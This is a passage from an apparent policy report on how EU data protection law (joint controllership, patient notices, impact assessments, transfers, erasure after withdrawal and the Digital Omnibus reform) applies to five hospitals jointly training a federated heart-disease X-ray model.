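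Joint controllers need an arrangement that sets out who does what, and they must make its main points available to patients. CVDLINK's *Building trustworthy AI for cardiovascular health* (2026) describes how one federated project on heart disease handled this. Its Joint Controller Agreement covers which data the partners may use, how they must protect them, what happens after an incident and how a partner can leave. A separate framework deals with ownership, access and intellectual property. A member of Trilateral Research, the firm that helped set up these rules, wrote the account. It explains the design but gives no example of the agreement working in a dispute or after a breach.

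The five hospitals could agree on terms like these:

| Matter | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Updates | The coordinator deletes each one after the round |
| Patients' requests | Each hospital answers its own patients and forwards other requests |
| Incidents | Whoever notices one tells the others within 24 hours |
| Leaving | The hospital stops training at once, and the next version of the model leaves out its data |
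| Release | All five must approve each new recipient of the model |
| Retesting | A named hospital repeats the attack tests every year and after any major change |

The 24-hour term leaves time to meet the GDPR's deadline, which is normally 72 hours for reporting a breach to the authority.

Patients can bring requests and compensation claims to any of the five hospitals, whatever the agreement says. For example, if the hospitals jointly chose an insecure server and a leak harmed 200 of hospital A's patients, those patients could claim the full amount from hospital E, which would then have to recover the other hospitals' shares. A small hospital should therefore check who would pay and whether the others have insurance.

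### Telling patients

Under *EDPS v SRB*, the duty to inform people about recipients depends on whether the data is personal from the controller's position, not the recipient's. If an update is personal data for hospital E, its notice to patients should name the coordinator, or at least describe the kind of organisation that receives the updates, even if the coordinator cannot identify patients from them.

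Producing anonymous data also counts as processing, so it needs a legal basis and an Article 9 exception. These are normally the same as for the training if both serve the same purpose. The EDPB wants controllers to say clearly that they will use personal data to produce anonymous data, which will then fall outside the GDPR. They should not call data "anonymous" or "de-identified" if somebody can still identify the people concerned.

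The hospitals could explain in their notice that each hospital keeps its X-rays but sends out numbers calculated from many patients' images. They could also state who receives those numbers and the small risk that someone could learn something about a patient from them. "Your data never leave the hospital" would be misleading if the updates are personal data.

### The impact assessment

The GDPR requires the impact assessment to describe the processing, explain why it is necessary and proportionate, and cover the risks and safeguards. The hospitals can write one joint assessment of the shared training, and each can add a short section about its own systems.

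The leak test, the membership audit and the privacy accountant's figures provide much of the evidence. The EDPB expects records of who tested a model, when and how, along with any advice from the data protection officer. The hospitals should also record which defences failed and why they rejected them.

If a high risk remains after these measures, the hospitals must consult the data protection authority before they start. The authority normally has up to eight weeks to respond and can add six more. The halted Swedish heart failure project shows why the hospitals should leave time for this.

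A data breach can make an earlier assessment out of date. If thieves copied hospital B's X-ray archive, they might be able to identify patients in images recovered from an old update, even if nobody could do so before. The EDPB says that after such an incident, the organisation that was breached should determine its role and whether it must notify the authority and the people affected. The risk of a breach is another reason to delete updates promptly.

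### Sending updates abroad

The GDPR's rules on international transfers cover updates that are personal data. They are harder to apply when an update is personal data for hospital E but anonymous for an independent American coordinator. For the duty to inform patients, the EDPB reads *EDPS v SRB* as treating such sharing as a transfer of personal data, even if the recipient cannot identify the patients. It is less certain that this reasoning extends to the rules on international transfers, but the hospitals would be unwise to assume it does not.

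The EDPB's list of parties that might try to identify people also includes foreign intelligence agencies, which may not be subject to the laws that limit domestic ones. Masking the updates reduces what these agencies could obtain from the coordinator, but the simplest solution is still to keep the server in the EEA and block access from elsewhere.

A hospital outside the EEA would receive the shared model after every round, so the other hospitals would have to decide whether the model is personal data at that stage. If it is, they need an adequacy decision or standard contractual clauses before the hospital joins.

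### When a patient withdraws after training

If a patient withdraws consent after training, the earlier training remains lawful, but the hospital must stop using the record. It is harder to decide what to do about a model already trained on that record.

A patient may be able to demand erasure from the model too, unless the model is anonymous and so contains no personal data. The GDPR makes an exception for scientific research where erasure would probably make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The five hospitals could hardly claim this for a final layer that takes half a day to retrain, but they would have a better argument if each run took months. A patient can also object to research even if the hospital never relied on consent, unless the research is necessary for a task in the public interest.

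The most reliable way to remove a patient's influence is to train again without the record. If 150 of the 30,000 patients withdrew in a year (an invented figure), retraining after each withdrawal would mean about three runs a week. Retraining once a year without everyone who has withdrawn is more practical, but patients might wait up to 12 months, and the hospitals would have to justify that delay and explain it in advance. They would also have to tell other hospitals that hold the old model to replace it, unless this was impossible or took disproportionate effort.

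Retraining can also weaken privacy for the patients who stay, because each run uses their records again. Five yearly runs at ε = 1 could add up to a total ε of 5. Retraining can even expose the patient who leaves. Anyone with the models from before and after a single withdrawal can compare a version trained with the record to one trained without it, as the EDPB's test does. Removing many patients at once makes it harder to learn about any one of them.

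Setting a strict privacy budget from the start avoids most of these problems. It limits each patient's influence on the model before anyone asks to withdraw, and it gives the hospitals their best argument that the model contains no personal data to erase.

### If one hospital trained unlawfully

If an authority finds after the release that hospital D had no valid Article 9 exception for its 2,700 patients' data, the consequences depend largely on whether the model is anonymous. If it is, the EDPB considers that the GDPR does not apply to running it and that D's mistake should not affect the model's later use. Hospital D would still be responsible for the unlawful training, and the GDPR would still apply to new patients' X-rays that doctors put into the model.

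If the model retains personal data, authorities decide case by case whether the original breach also makes the later use unlawful. An outside hospital F that wants to use the model should check where the data came from and whether an authority or court has found a breach. The EDPB expects a more thorough check when the later use is riskier. A mistake at one hospital could make the model difficult for all of them to use, so the agreement should require each hospital to document its legal ground before training.

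### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changing the GDPR's definition of personal data as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that data that could be used to identify someone would not necessarily have been personal under the proposal. Under the Commission's text, an organisation that could not identify a person would not have held personal data merely because a later recipient could. This would have helped an independent coordinator that wanted to pass updates on, but it conflicts with the EDPB's view of such transfers.

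The EDPB and the EDPS objected that the law should say what personal data is "instead of what it is not", according to IAPP's *EU member states leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also opposed letting the Commission decide when pseudonymised data stop being personal, because this would change the scope of data protection law. The member states deleted the proposed definition and the proposed article on pseudonymisation from their first compromise text, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council effectively kills proposed revision of GDPR*. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, kept the current definition in the position it agreed on 21 October 2026.

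White reports that the Council's position would also allow the use of sensitive data to train AI models, with new safeguards, and clarify the legal basis for using personal data in training. In *AI* (2026), the Austrian campaign group noyb is much more critical, saying that developers could assume an overriding "legitimate interest" whenever they use personal data for AI. The proposed text refers to people's right to object and to the duty to take protective measures, but noyb argues that these would apply anyway and so add no protection. noyb campaigns against the change and is mainly concerned with large technology companies, but its point about the safeguards is fair.

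The rule on legitimate interest would do little for public hospitals, which cannot use that basis for their official tasks. The exception for sensitive data could matter more, because every hospital needs an Article 9 exception to train on X-rays. Latvia opposed an earlier version of this exception in comments published by the Council of the EU (2026), arguing that an exception for one technology would undermine the GDPR's technological neutrality and could fragment the law. The exception might also disappoint hospitals, since the German and Dutch rules that cause them the most trouble are national law.

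Stan (2026) reported in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one* that industry found the reform too slow, while digital rights groups thought it went too far. In November, a coalition that includes the French human rights league urged legislators not to sacrifice citizens' rights for simplification (*Un an plus tard, une large coalition lance un appel aux législateurs*, 2026).

The Council cannot start negotiating the final text until the European Parliament agrees its own position. Members of the Parliament have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. In December 2026 the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv reported in *Digital Omnibus* that the Parliament had paused its talks because its largest group, the centre-right European People's Party, was split. The five hospitals should plan around the present definition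 and Article 9 exceptions.
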